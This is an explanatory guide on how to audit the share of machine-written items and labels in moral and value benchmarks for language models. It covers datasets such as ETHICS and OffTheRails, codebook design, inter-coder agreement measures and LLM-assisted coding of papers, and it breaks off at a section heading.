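# How to audit the share of machine-written items and labels in moral and value benchmarks

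## What moral and value benchmarks contain, and where a language model can enter

A moral or value benchmark is a fixed set of test questions for a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers use it to find out how the model judges right and wrong, or which values it favours when two conflict. Benchmarks typically consist of items and labels. An *item* is the text the model judges or answers, such as a short scenario, a dilemma with two options, or a statement from a questionnaire. A *label* is the judgement, value or rating assigned to the item. In the ETHICS benchmark, "I broke into a building" is an item and "wrong" is its label. Researchers usually score a model by counting how often its answers match the labels. Some benchmarks have no right answers. Their labels record which value each option represents, and the result is a profile of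 the model's preferences.

A dataset's items and labels can come from different sources; for example, all the items can be machine-written and all the labels human. *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* (Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 45 datasets, therefore records the two sources separately. Auditors also have to estimate the machine-made share of items and labels separately.

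### Four combinations

People wrote and labelled the examples in ETHICS, the dataset described in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, wrote most of its more than 130,000 examples. About 11,000 longer scenarios came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. For three of the dataset's five parts, five other workers relabelled each crowdsourced example, and it was kept only if at least four of them agreed. The Reddit posts were labelled by the forum's votes, with a minimum of 100 votes and 95% agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues collected the data in spring 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT appeared.

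Pan and colleagues released the MACHIAVELLI benchmark in 2023. Clausen and colleagues classify its scenarios as web-crawled text, taken from fictional games in which players can do harm and break ethical rules. They classify its labels as synthetic, meaning that a language model produced them. By that classification, a model taking the test plays through existing fiction, and another model's labels determine which acts count as violations.

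OffTheRails has the opposite arrangement, with a model writing parts of the items and people judging them. Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, began with a diagram of causes and effects that fixed three features of a dilemma: whether the harm is a means to the good outcome or a side effect of it, whether the harm would have happened anyway, and whether the agent causes it or fails to prevent it. GPT-4 wrote the details (a person, an opportunity, a harm, a benefit), and the researchers combined them into stories. Each feature has two settings, so each of the 50 scenarios has eight versions, for a total of 400 items. Human participants then judged how permissible each act was and whether the agent intended the harm.

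One hundred participants rated only 80 of the 400 items in OffTheRails, taken from 10 scenarios. Each participant rated 16 items, and each of the 80 items received 20 ratings. The other 320 items have no human judgement from this experiment, so "model-written items with human labels" accurately describes only a fifth of the benchmark.

In the last combination, models supply both parts. *Right vs. Right* (Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2024) uses dilemmas in which two defensible values conflict, such as truth and loyalty or justice and mercy. Yuan and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to find 23 domains where such conflicts occur, from healthcare to sports. For each domain and each of four value pairs, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet each produced ten scenarios with two actions, one for each value. This gave 1,840 responses (23 × 4 × 10 × 2), of which they kept the 1,730 that followed the required format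 exactly and in which the model's own explanation mentioned both values. They describe no step in which a person read the scenarios or confirmed that an action expressed the value assigned to it.

That assignment is the label here, and it is open to dispute. In the published example for truth against loyalty, a woman learns that her brother is cheating on his wife. One action is to keep the secret. The other is to confront her brother and urge him to confess, which leaves his wife unaware for now and could also be seen as loyal. A benchmark that counts this second action as choosing truth relies on the generating model's classification of the action.

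A figure for the machine-made share needs a unit, because counting datasets and counting items can give very different results. Excluding MACHIAVELLI, two of the other three datasets (67%) have machine-written items. But those two hold only 2,130 items, against more than 130,000 in ETHICS, so the share by items is under 2%.

### Ways a model takes part

The simplest way for a language model to enter a benchmark is to write its items from scratch. For *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), o4-mini, GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet wrote 600 moral dilemmas, of which the researchers kept 60. The prompt named the principles to be tested and required several stakeholders, a neutral tone, generic names and no obviously correct answer. The researchers used three models "to avoid the bias" of a single one, much as Yuan and colleagues added Claude to GPT-3.5. Mixing generators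 probably dilutes the patterns specific to any one model, but it doesn't reduce patterns the models share.

A model can also write from examples. MoralChoice is a dataset of scenarios with two possible actions each. Clausen and colleagues report that its clear-cut scenarios came from prompts without examples, while its ambiguous ones came from prompts that included examples by scholars. People contributed more to OffTheRails, setting the structure and some of the wording of every story, but its items still count as machine-written because a language model produced part of their text.

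Rewriting starts from an existing item. The survey lists models that changed a character's gender, added a role to a scenario, paraphrased it, or turned it into an instance that conflicts with the original. In these cases, a person may have devised the situation while a model wrote much of the text, and a dataset can be taken for human-written because its source was. Translation raises a similar problem. HistoiresMorales translates an English collection of moral stories into French automatically, with only a small subset checked by hand for cultural fit, so its wording comes from a model even though people wrote the plots.

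Labelling adds a judgement to an item without changing the item. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) introduced Moral RolePlay, a test of whether models can play villains. Its character scenes come from an older corpus, and Gemini 2.5 Pro annotated them along four dimensions. The central one is the character's moral standing, from paragon (level 1) to villain (level 4).

Filtering by a language model is easy to overlook because it adds no text or labels. For ETHICS, Hendrycks and colleagues trained two small language models on four fifths of the candidate examples, measured their errors on the remaining fifth, and repeated this five times with different splits. The examples on which the two models had the largest errors became the "Hard Test" set. People wrote and labelled everything in that set, so none of it counts as machine-written or machine-labelled, but the models' errors determined which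 examples were included. An auditor should probably note such filtering separately and leave it out of the share.

### Disclosed and undisclosed use, checked and unchecked labels

The uses described so far are disclosed, meaning that the makers of a dataset, or a survey of their papers, name the step at which a model was used. Use is undisclosed when the makers leave it out or don't know about it, as when a crowdworker hired to write or judge scenarios gives the task to a chatbot. An early collection date is some evidence against undisclosed use. For *Interpretation modeling* (2023), workers marked moral judgements in blog sentences between April and August 2022. Because ChatGPT came out only on 30 November of that year, the paper assumes that they did so by hand. This assumption is reasonable but not certain, since researchers were already using GPT-3 in 2020. For a later dataset such as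 *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese ethics benchmark with sentences written by workers, a reader would need the collection dates before making the same argument.

Some machine-made labels have been checked by a person. *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) draws a test set of 18,387 value-situation pairs from Value Kaleidoscope, which it describes as dilemmas that GPT-4 labelled and human annotators validated. Such labels still count as machine-made because a language model assigned them, but an audit should record the human check separately. Approving a plausible judgement is easier than reaching it unprompted, so approval is weaker evidence of what people think. "Validated" can also mean anything from a review of every label to a glance at a sample.

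### Why the share matters

Readers tend to take a high score on a moral benchmark as a sign that a model agrees with people. If a model supplied the labels, the score measures agreement with that model. Suppose that a fraction *m* of the labels is machine-made, and that the tested model matches human labels at a rate *h* and machine-made labels at a rate *g*. Its score is then

$$A = (1 - m)\,h + m\,g$$

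Suppose a machine wrote a share *m* of the labels, and the tested model matches those labels at rate *g* and the human labels at rate *h*. If it would also have matched people at rate *h* on the machine-labelled items, its overall score *A* overstates its agreement with people by *m*(*g* − *h*). With invented figures of *m* = 0.4, *h* = 0.75 and *g* = 0.90, the score is 81% and the overstatement is six percentage points. If the tested model agrees less with the labelling model than with people, the score understates its agreement with people. When the source of each label is recorded, auditors can compute *h* and *g* separately, which largely removes the problem.

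Machine-written items cause a subtler problem, because they determine which questions the benchmark contains. Clausen and colleagues warn that synthetic data may follow patterns of style, situation and judgement that natural text lacks, and that using models' output to evaluate models is circular. *Right vs. Right* is close to a pure case of this. GPT-3.5 wrote 820 of its 1,730 dilemmas, assigned the actions in them to values, and was then one of the 20 models tested on the full set. Yuan and colleagues report that models choose truth over loyalty 93% of the time, but the figure may partly reflect how two of the tested models write such conflicts. Nobody can tell how much without a comparison set written by people.

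Machine-written items can still be legitimate. Fränken and colleagues had good reasons to use them, because scenarios from the internet or from crowdworkers vary in quality and over-represent some groups, while the careful vignettes of experimental psychology are few. Their human participants also responded to the generated stories broadly as earlier research on moral judgement would predict. They rated harm as less permissible when it was a means to an end than when it was a side effect, and less permissible when it was avoidable. Whether someone caused the harm or failed to prevent it made no credible difference, and the effects were rather weak overall. Fränken and colleagues suspect that the stories were part of the reason, since readers may have assumed that somebody else would do the same thing. GPT-4 also confused means with side effects when it wrote both versions at once, so the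 researchers had to request them separately. The items were usable but needed supervision, and it took human judgements to show where they fell short. When those judgements serve as the labels, models are still compared with people, even though a model wrote the items.

A second defence applies where the label follows from a stated principle. If the question is whether an action breaks a given rule, the rule settles the answer and no survey of opinion is needed. Clausen and colleagues accept that circularity may be tolerable in this setting, which they call normative ethics. But they add that most studies aim to capture the moral judgements people actually make, and they see strong limitations in synthetic labels for that purpose. Even where a principle settles the label, the items still need a check against their prompts. MoralChoice generated each ambiguous scenario around a particular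 moral rule, and three annotators judged whether each action broke it. When *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reused the scenarios, it kept only those where the annotators agreed that exactly one of the two actions broke the rule. The same defence could apply to *Right vs. Right*, since its prompt stated which value each action should follow, but without a comparable check the defence depends on the two models having followed the prompt.

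Labels written by humans aren't necessarily good either. In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), both trained as academic philosophers, relabelled 100 random prompts from each of three parts of ETHICS. In the utilitarianism part, where the task is to say which of two situations is more pleasant, they disagreed with the crowdworkers' label on 19% of the pairs and judged that 17% needed more context to be answered properly. A good model might do better than the crowdworkers. The machine-made share therefore measures where a benchmark's contents came from, and auditors need a separate test of their quality.

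Auditors can estimate the share of machine-written items and labels in five ways. They can code papers by hand, using written rules to categorize what each paper discloses about its items and labels. They can run a detector, a program that scores how likely it is that a language model wrote a given text, on individual items. They can estimate the machine-written share of a whole dataset, without classifying individual items, by comparing its word use and style with texts of known origin. They can test the labels for signs that a model made judgements that a paper credits to people. They can also write to the authors to ask how the items and labels were produced.

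## Choosing the datasets and coding their papers by hand

Auditors first list the datasets and decide what to count. They then write down rules for reading the papers, and two people apply those rules separately. Finally, the auditors measure how much the two people agree and settle the cases where they don't.

### Setting the sampling frame

The *sampling frame* is the list of datasets that an audit samples from and that its results apply to. Most auditors build it with a keyword search. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of language-model benchmarks of all kinds, started from 46,114 articles in the proceedings of six machine-learning and language-processing conferences. It kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model". GPT-4o mini screened these for relevance and passed 522, which 29 expert reviewers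 cut to 445.

Such a search misses everything outside the chosen venues, including, as Bean and colleagues mention, benchmarks that companies release without peer review and those in specialist journals. It also misses papers that use other words, such as a moral benchmark whose abstract uses the phrase "corpus of norms". Only 14 of the 2,189 matches dated from 2018 or 2019.

Search keywords can also bias the sample. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied how papers on natural language processing (NLP) report human annotation. They found papers using 34 terms, such as "crowdworker" and "human judgment", then drew 3,000 more at random from the same venues and years for comparison. About 80% of the keyword matches contained human annotation they could code, against only 36% of the random papers, so the keywords saved a lot of reading. But where the two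 samples differed significantly in how they described annotation, the gap averaged 5.2 percentage points and reached 18. For moral benchmarks, the search terms should describe the subject ("moral", "ethics", "values", "norms") and never the source of the data, because searching for "crowdsourced" or "synthetic" would bias the share the audit is meant to measure.

Snowballing starts from a few known datasets and follows citations, back to the papers they cite and forward to the papers that cite them. It finds datasets whatever words their abstracts use, but it tends to stay within one research community, and the newest datasets have few citations to follow. Clausen and colleagues mapped which of their 45 moral datasets borrow data from one another. They found such links for 27 datasets, most of which trace back to ETHICS, Scruples (anecdotes and dilemmas from Reddit) or Social-Chem-101 (everyday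 norms that crowdworkers wrote down). An auditor who followed only these links would miss the other 18, including OffTheRails and MACHIAVELLI.

Community lists are online catalogues that researchers maintain by hand. They can include company releases and datasets without a formal paper, which the other two routes tend to miss. The lists omit anything their contributors haven't heard of, and a list without a written rule for inclusion doesn't represent a defined population of datasets.

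Searching by two routes makes it possible to estimate roughly how many datasets both missed. Suppose a keyword search finds 40 moral benchmarks and a community list holds 30, with 20 on both. The search found two thirds of the list. If it also found two thirds of all moral benchmarks, the total is about 60 (40 × 30 / 20). The two routes together found 50, so some 10 are missing. This estimate is probably too low, because the datasets one route misses tend to be obscure ones that the other misses too.

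Auditors who screen a long list of papers with a language model should also read some of the rejected ones, because human coders will notice wrongly included papers as they read but won't see wrongly rejected ones unless they look for them. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, a study of how papers report human evaluation of long generated texts, had three models vote on which papers qualified. The models rejected 1,729 papers for having no human evaluation. The researchers read 50 of these and found that 3 did contain one. At that rate, the models wrongly rejected about 100 papers. The researchers also sampled 356 of the papers the models had passed and found that 72 did not qualify.

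### Choosing what to count

An invented set of five datasets shows how far apart the possible shares can lie.

| Dataset | Items | Machine-written items | Studies that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 | 0 | 60 |
| B | 3,000 | 600 | 10 |
| C | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 |
| D | 800 | 400 | 5 |
| E | 200 | 200 | 5 |

Four of the five datasets contain some machine-written items (80%), and two contain nothing else (40%). By items the share is only 8.8% (2,200 of 25,000), because dataset A outweighs the rest. To weight by use, let $p_i$ be the machine-written fraction of dataset $i$ and $u_i$ the number of studies that use it. Then

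$$\text{share weighted by use} = \frac{\sum_i u_i\,p_i}{\sum_i u_i} = \frac{0 + 2 + 20 + 2.5 + 5}{100} = 29.5\%$$

All four figures are correct. The share of datasets with any machine content shows how common the practice is among dataset makers, while the share weighted by use shows how much a typical published result depends on machine content. The second is harder to get because many papers cite a dataset without running it, and someone has to separate these from the papers that do run it. An audit should report at least one share counted by dataset and one counted by item. Auditors face the same choice for labels.

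Auditors can code smaller units than they report. Kunilovskaya and colleagues coded each annotation task separately, because one paper can contain several tasks with different annotators and instructions. The papers they coded averaged 1.66 tasks. Mei and colleagues coded only the first human evaluation that each paper described, which is quicker but leaves out any others. For moral benchmarks, the most useful unit is probably the *component*, a group of items produced in the same way. ETHICS has at least two, the crowdworkers' examples and the Reddit posts. Auditors can combine components to calculate any of the shares above, but they can't recover the components from a single code for the whole dataset.

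### Derived datasets and double counting

Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of the 445 benchmarks they studied reused data from an existing benchmark. Among the moral datasets, MMLU, a broad exam for language models, includes material from ETHICS, and MMMLU and Global-MMLU both build on MMLU. Clausen and colleagues report that nine later datasets directly include norms from Social-Chem-101. Their table also lists one set of vignettes twice, because two papers published it at the same time.

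An auditor who counts each of these datasets in full will count the same items several times. Suppose a sixth dataset, F, copies all 20,000 human-written items of dataset A and adds 1,000 machine-written ones. The six datasets then hold 46,000 items, of which 3,200 (7.0%) are machine-written. Counting each item once leaves 26,000 items and raises the machine-written share to 12.3%. The copies make machine writing look rarer than it is. If F had copied dataset C instead, the copies would have made it look more common.

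An audit can avoid double counting by recording a parent for every component and counting an exact copy only once, under its original source. A translation or paraphrase by a language model counts as a new machine-written item with a link to its parent. Clausen and colleagues also separate datasets that include another dataset's items from those that only used them as examples when writing new ones, since the latter contain no copies to remove.

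A share counted by dataset should include both MMMLU and Global-MMLU, because they are separate releases that people use separately. But they aren't independent evidence about how researchers make moral benchmarks. One solution is to report the share twice, once counting every dataset and once counting each family of derived datasets as one.

### Writing the codebook

A *codebook* is a set of written rules for sorting what a paper reports into categories. Existing codebooks lack some of what this audit needs. Bean and colleagues ask coders to tick every source of a benchmark's items, so a benchmark with ten machine-written items gets the same tick as one with ten thousand. Their questions about the task include no separate field for who supplied the reference answers. Clausen and colleagues code scenarios and labels separately, but their table doesn't show how much of a dataset came from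 each source.

The fields below would cover the cases in this field. Coders fill them in once per component.

| Field | Values |
|---|---|
| Parent | None, or the dataset that supplied the items |
| Size | Number of items, or not stated |
| Item source | Human, machine, mixed (with numbers), not stated |
| Model's part in the items | Wrote from scratch, wrote from examples, filled a template, rewrote, translated |
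| Label source | Human, machine, mixed (with numbers), no labels, not stated |
| Human check of machine-made labels | All, a sample (with its size), none, not stated |
| What the checkers saw | The item alone, the item with the machine's label, not stated |
| Filtering by a model | Yes, no, not stated |
| Collection dates | Dates, or not stated |
| Evidence | The passage that supports each answer, and where it stands |

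The most important rule is that coders may enter "human" only if the paper says that people wrote the items or assigned the labels. Otherwise, if the paper doesn't give the source, they enter "not stated", however likely human work seems. Mei and colleagues used a single answer, "No or N/A", both for papers that didn't do something and for papers that didn't mention it. That works in a study of reporting, but in an audit of sources it would count every dataset without a stated source as human-made. A separate "not stated" value lets the audit give a range. If 15 of 45 datasets have machine-made labels, 24 have human labels and 6 are coded "not stated", the machine-made share lies between 33% (15/45) and 47% (21/45).

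The codebook should also list the places coders have to check. Mei and colleagues found that 20% of the papers they read gave the details of their human evaluation only in the appendix. The generation prompts for moral benchmarks can likewise be in an appendix or in the files released with the data.

The coding rules will need revising after the first attempt. Two researchers on that study applied draft rules to five papers at a time, compared answers and revised the rules. After four rounds, they settled on 37 questions. New coders then trained for three weeks, first on ten papers and then on five more.

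### Three hard cases

In one dataset, GPT-4o scored 1,079 scenarios based on moral foundations theory, which traces moral judgement to a few shared concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty. The author checked 10% of the scores. The label source is "machine" rather than "mixed" for all the labels except any that the author changed. The human check is "a sample", with a size of about 108. The source of the scenarios needs its own code, because we can't tell who wrote them from how they were scored.

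A check of that size gives only limited evidence that the scores are correct. Even if the author drew the 108 scenarios at random and found no mistakes, the true error rate could still be almost 3% (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size), or about 30 wrong scores in the full set. The check is weaker still if the author saw GPT-4o's score before judging, so the codebook has a field for what the checkers saw.

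The benchmark for Artificial Moral Assistants, language models meant to help people think through moral questions, contains generated content that people then annotated, so its item source is "machine". How to code the labels depends on what "annotated" means. If people judged each item afresh, the labels are human. If they saw a verdict from the model and confirmed it, the labels are machine-made with a full human check, and only the ones they overturned are human. Coders have to look for the annotators' instructions to learn which happened. If these don't settle it, coders can reasonably code the labels as "human", since people annotated them, and what the annotators saw as "not stated". If the audit had only one field per dataset, coders would have to call this benchmark either synthetic or human, and would misdescribe either its labels or its items.

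BiGGen Bench is a broad test of language models that includes some moral scenarios. Clausen and colleagues found that a few of these scenarios matched other researchers' dilemmas exactly, but they couldn't determine where the rest came from. The text of their survey lists BiGGen Bench among the benchmarks that draw on scholars' material, so an auditor who relied on that passage alone might enter "human" for the whole benchmark. Under the codebook, the auditor should instead record a small component with a parent and human-written items, and a larger one with "not stated". The auditor should then read the benchmark's own paper and files, and write to its makers if those don't help.

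### Coding twice and measuring agreement

Two people should code every paper without seeing each other's answers. Kunilovskaya and colleagues did this for a reference set of 41 papers and estimated that the staff time cost €6,300, or about €150 a paper. At that rate, double coding 45 datasets, the number in the survey, would cost around €7,000, so there is little reason to code only a sample.

The simplest measure of agreement is the fraction of papers to which both coders gave the same answer. It flatters them, because two people who guess will also agree some of the time. *Kappa* corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

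$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here are two coders' answers for 50 invented datasets, where "other" covers both "human" and "not stated".

| | Coder 2: machine-written | Coder 2: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 1: machine-written | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Coder 1: other | 6 | 28 | 34 |
| Total | 18 | 32 | 50 |

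The coders agree on 40 of the 50 datasets, so the observed agreement $p_o$ is 0.80. Cohen's kappa, the most common version, estimates the chance agreement $p_e$ from how often each coder used each answer. The first coder chose "machine-written" 32% of the time and the second 36%, so $p_e$ = 0.32 × 0.36 + 0.68 × 0.64 = 0.55 and kappa is 0.56. The Brennan–Prediger version sets $p_e = 1/q$, on the assumption that a guessing coder picks each of the $q$ possible answers equally often. With two answers, $p_e$ is 0.50 and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

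The two versions of kappa can differ widely when one answer is rare. Suppose the coders agree on "machine-written" for only 1 dataset and on "other" for 39, and disagree on the remaining 10, with each coder choosing "machine-written" for 5 of them. Agreement is still 80% and the Brennan–Prediger kappa is still 0.60, but Cohen's kappa falls to 0.05. Kunilovskaya and colleagues got a similar result with Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure. Their coders agreed 88.7% of the time on whether a paper gave the annotators' country of origin, but alpha was −0.05 because hardly any papers did. An audit should therefore publish the table along with any kappa.

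The table also shows that the share could range from 24% to 44%, depending on how the disputes are resolved. The two coders' own shares, 32% and 36%, are close partly because their disagreements cancel out.

Coders settle disputes by going back to the evidence passages. Kunilovskaya and colleagues had the coders discuss each disagreement and brought in a third person when they couldn't resolve it. Many disputes come from slips, such as missing an appendix, and end once someone points to the relevant sentence. When both readings of a sentence are reasonable, the paper is ambiguous, and "not stated" is a better final answer than a majority vote. Agreement figures should use the codes from before the discussion, because resolving the disputes makes agreement nearly perfect.

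Bean and colleagues had one reviewer code each article and double-coded a random sample of 46 articles. The mean Brennan–Prediger kappa over 30 categorical questions was .524. This corresponds to agreement on 76% of papers for a question with two possible answers and 64% for a question with four. Agreement on where the items came from could be well above or below this average.

What would a kappa of .524 imply for a reported share? Assume a yes/no question and two coders who each err at the same rate $e$, independently of each other and equally often in both directions. The Brennan–Prediger kappa then equals $(1-2e)^2$, so $e$ is about 14%. A true share $\pi$ shows up in one coder's answers as

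$$\pi(1-e) + (1-\pi)e$$

If coders made errors in both directions at the same 14% rate, a true share of 30% would come out as about 36%, and a true share of 10% as 21%. Such errors inflate small shares because there are more human-made datasets to misread than machine-made ones. But the two rates are probably not equal, since a tired coder is more likely to miss a sentence about GPT-4 than to record one that isn't there. If all the errors were omissions, at the same 14% rate, a true 30% would come out as 26%. At this level of agreement, a single-coded share near 30% could easily be off by five points or so in either direction. The usual margin of error for 445 papers, about four points, doesn't include these coding errors.

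The fields that matter most for measuring a machine-made share also seem to be among the harder ones to code. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, pairs of human coders agreed 79.2% of the time overall, with an alpha of 0.585. They agreed only 66.2% of the time on who had done the annotation, which an audit needs to identify the label source, and 49.3% of the time on the total number of annotated items, which it needs to calculate any share by items.

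### Letting a language model read the papers

Hand coding is impractical for thousands of papers, so researchers have started to give the codebook to a language model. Kunilovskaya and colleagues tested six models. They gave each one a paper as plain text, a taxonomy of 26 categories with the exact permitted answers, and an instruction to keep looking after the first annotation section, since models tended to stop there. They compared the models' answers with a *gold set* of human answers for 72 annotation tasks, taken from the 41 papers that people had coded twice before settling their disagreements. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the gold set 79.9% of the time, with an alpha of 0.606. The researchers then ran it on 1,995 more papers, which cost €8,300, or roughly €4 per paper.

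That looks as good as the human coders' 79.2% and 0.585, but the model was compared with settled labels, while each human coder was compared with another fallible coder. The model's agreement with individual coders' original answers was 74.8%, with an alpha of 0.602. The gold set was also easier to code than the literature as a whole. The researchers started with 61 papers and dropped 20, either because nobody could settle how many annotation tasks they contained or because they had more than three difficult ones. Benchmarks with several components and sources would probably be dropped for the same reasons.

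The study's closest equivalent to a label-source field is its question about who did the annotation. The model agreed with the gold set on this question only 59.4% of the time, with an alpha of 0.384, and did worse than the human pairs.

Mei and colleagues were stricter about which model answers they used. They coded 284 papers by hand and had GPT-4o-mini (in places their paper calls it GPT-4o) answer the same questions from each paper's abstract, introduction and relevant sections, which were identified by keywords. They refined the prompts on 26 papers and tested them on 125 others. They reported the model's answers only for the 13 of 31 tested questions on which its accuracy exceeded 75%.

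The model failed on several questions that an audit of sources would need to answer. It scored 72% on whether a language model had evaluated the outputs, 71% on where the annotators came from and 74% on whether they were experts. It scored 50% on whether the paper included the annotators' guidelines, which is no better than chance on a yes/no question, and 34% on the form of the annotation task.

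Some of the model's passing scores were lower than a program that always answered "no" would have gotten. The model scored 88% on whether a paper reported an ethics review, but only 11% of the hand-coded papers did, so always answering "no" would have scored about 89%. The same is true for filtering bad annotations (90%, against about 94% for always "no") and for restrictions on who could take part (83%, against about 86%). Accuracy is a poor test for rare practices, and machine-made labels will be rare in some collections. Auditors should instead report, for each field, the fraction of true cases the model found and how often it wrongly answered "yes".

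The human answers in that study were uncertain, so some of the model's apparent mistakes may be the coders'. The study measured agreement between coders on five papers and gives two different values of kappa for each question type: 0.51 and 0.54 for yes/no questions, and around 0.5 and 0.25–0.3 for multiple-choice questions.

A third study shows that models can overcount. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) had three models vote on four yes/no questions about each of 14,171 papers, and a fourth model revise the answers. In 110 papers coded by people, the models missed almost nothing, but between 16% and 28% of their "yes" answers were wrong, depending on the question. On whether a paper used a language model as a judge, they found every true case and were right in 84% of their "yes" answers, so a raw count would be about 19% too high (1/0.84). These errors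 are acceptable for Yang and colleagues' purpose, which was to miss few papers, but they would distort an estimated share unless the auditor corrected the count with the gold set.

They also found that converting papers from PDF to text destroyed most tables. Human readers extracted an average of 13.86 comparisons per paper, while the model extracted 4.31, mostly because it never received the tables containing the numbers. An auditor looking for the number of items from each source should expect the same problem, since papers often put these counts in tables.

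Language models are safer as a tool for finding relevant passages. All three studies had the model supply supporting passages for at least some of its answers, and a person can check a passage in seconds. For a few dozen moral benchmarks, people can do the coding and use the model to catch sentences they overlooked. For several hundred, the gold set has to be large and include papers the model rejected. If 20 of 125 gold papers have machine-made labels and the model finds 16 of them, its true detection rate could be from about 58% to 92%.

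### What the papers leave out

Coding records what a paper claims about its data, and some papers give few details. In Kunilovskaya and colleagues' sample, about one annotation task in ten had no information on who did the work, even though the sample favoured papers that mentioned annotation in their title or abstract. In Mei and colleagues' sample, 65% of papers didn't name a recruitment platform and 15% didn't give the number of annotated samples. Kunilovskaya and colleagues add that failure to report a practice isn't evidence that it was absent. More coders or better training won't recover information that a paper leaves out.

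Vague wording is harder to handle because coders can mistake it for an answer. "We constructed 500 dilemmas" is true whether the researchers wrote them or prompted GPT-4 for them. "We curated" may mean writing, selecting or editing. Two coders with the same reading habits may both enter "human" for such a sentence, which will raise their kappa. The codebook can reduce these errors by listing these verbs and assigning them to "not stated" unless the paper specifies who or what wrote the items.

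A paper can also be wrong because its authors left out a model's help or didn't know that crowdworkers had used a chatbot. Two careful coders would still agree perfectly on such a paper, so kappa, which measures only how consistently people read the text, would not reveal the error. Mistakes in the opposite direction are probably rare, because few researchers have a reason to credit a model with work that people did. The share that coding finds is therefore best read as a minimum, as long as "not stated" is left out of the machine-made count.

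## What published counts have found

Three reviews of where benchmark data comes from put the machine-made share anywhere from 4% to 53%, depending on what counts as machine-made. Clausen and colleagues covered 45 datasets for testing moral judgement, from 2020 to 2025. Bean and colleagues covered 445 language-model benchmarks on all subjects, published in conference papers from 2018 to 2024. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) covered 144 open datasets for testing or improving language-model safety, with a cutoff of 17 December 2024. It classes 23 of these as "value alignment" datasets, which concern models' ethical, moral or social behaviour and include ETHICS and Scruples. All three reviews depend on what dataset makers disclosed, so they miss undisclosed use.

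The table's figures for moral datasets come from adding up the entries in Clausen and colleagues' tables and diagrams. The other two reviews report their percentages directly.

| Review | Datasets covered | What counts as machine-made | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clausen and colleagues | 45 moral datasets, 2020–2025 | A model wrote, altered or labelled some part | 24 (53%) |
| Clausen and colleagues | The same 45 | A model wrote or altered some items | 21 (47%) |
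| Clausen and colleagues | The same 45 | A model assigned some labels | 9 (20%) |
| Clausen and colleagues | The same 45 | All items came from a model | 2 (4%) |
| Bean and colleagues | 445 benchmarks of all kinds, 2018–2024 | A model generated some items | 31.2% |
| Bean and colleagues | The same 445 | Synthetic examples increased the benchmark's size | 47.5% |
| Röttger and colleagues | 102 safety datasets, 2023–2024 | Models generated every prompt or question | 21 (20.6%) |

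Most of the spread comes from the definitions. The highest and lowest figures in the table both describe the same 45 datasets.

### Items, labels and entire datasets

Language models contributed to 24 of the moral datasets. They generated new examples for 16, altered existing text for six, and labelled material from another source, such as film scripts, for three. These numbers add up to 25 because models both altered text and supplied labels for the Moral Turing Test.

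Models helped produce the items in 21 datasets and the labels in nine, including six datasets where they helped with both. The lower count for labels is somewhat reassuring, because machine-made labels cause the more direct form of circularity. Based on what their makers disclose, at most a fifth of these datasets have that problem.

Models were the only source of labels for three of the nine: MACHIAVELLI, CharMoral (actions of film characters) and MSQAD (questions based on Human Rights Watch articles). The other six also list people as a source of labels, but their roles can differ. ValuePrism, the dataset released with Value Kaleidoscope, lists crowdworkers because they validated GPT-4's output. Its labels would count as machine-made with a human check under the codebook proposed earlier, which would raise the number of datasets with machine-made labels from three to four.

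Clausen and colleagues name only five datasets whose machine-made parts crowdworkers validated and corrected: MoralChoice, GenMO, ValuePrism, CMoralEval and HistoiresMorales. They also mention expert review for CMoralEval and OffTheRails. In total, they mention human checks for six of the 24 datasets. Some of the other 18 may also have been checked, since the survey wasn't designed to count checks.

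Of the 45 datasets in the survey, only OffTheRails and Moral Beliefs took all their items from models, and both have at least some human labels, so none of the 45 is wholly machine-made. The survey may understate how many moral datasets are wholly machine-made, because it leaves out some of them, such as the one from *Right vs. Right*.

Benchmarks of other kinds rarely come from a model alone either. Only 33.6% of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues studied took their items from a single source. The most common single source was another benchmark, at 7.7% of the total, so at most 7.7% could consist entirely of model-generated items.

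Datasets written entirely by models are more common in safety than in moral evaluation. Röttger and colleagues found that models, most often a version of GPT-3.5, had generated all the prompts or questions in 21 of the 102 safety datasets (21%) released in 2023 and 2024. In the same two years, only two of 24 moral datasets (8%) took all their items from models. With so few moral datasets, the gap could be due to chance, but it may also exist because a safety test can consist of short prompts without labels. In one case, researchers had GPT-3.5 generate 200 harmful questions. A moral dilemma usually needs more context, and its makers often start from human examples, which count as a second source.

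The 20.6% also leaves out datasets that models only extended. For example, one team used a Llama model to expand a small set of expert-written cyberattack instructions into 1,000 prompts. Röttger and colleagues describe this practice as common in recent datasets but don't count how many use it. We can't get that count by subtracting the other categories from the total, because the categories overlap. They cite DecodingTrust, a large safety benchmark, as an example of both templates and model-generated additions. The share of safety datasets with any machine-written items is therefore above 20.6%, by an unknown amount.

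Röttger and colleagues also report the 20.6% for all safety datasets together, so it may not hold for the 23 on value alignment. Those include opinion surveys and crowdsourced norms, which come from people by design. An auditor could calculate the share for these 23 from the published spreadsheet, which records how each dataset was made.

### What "synthetic" covers

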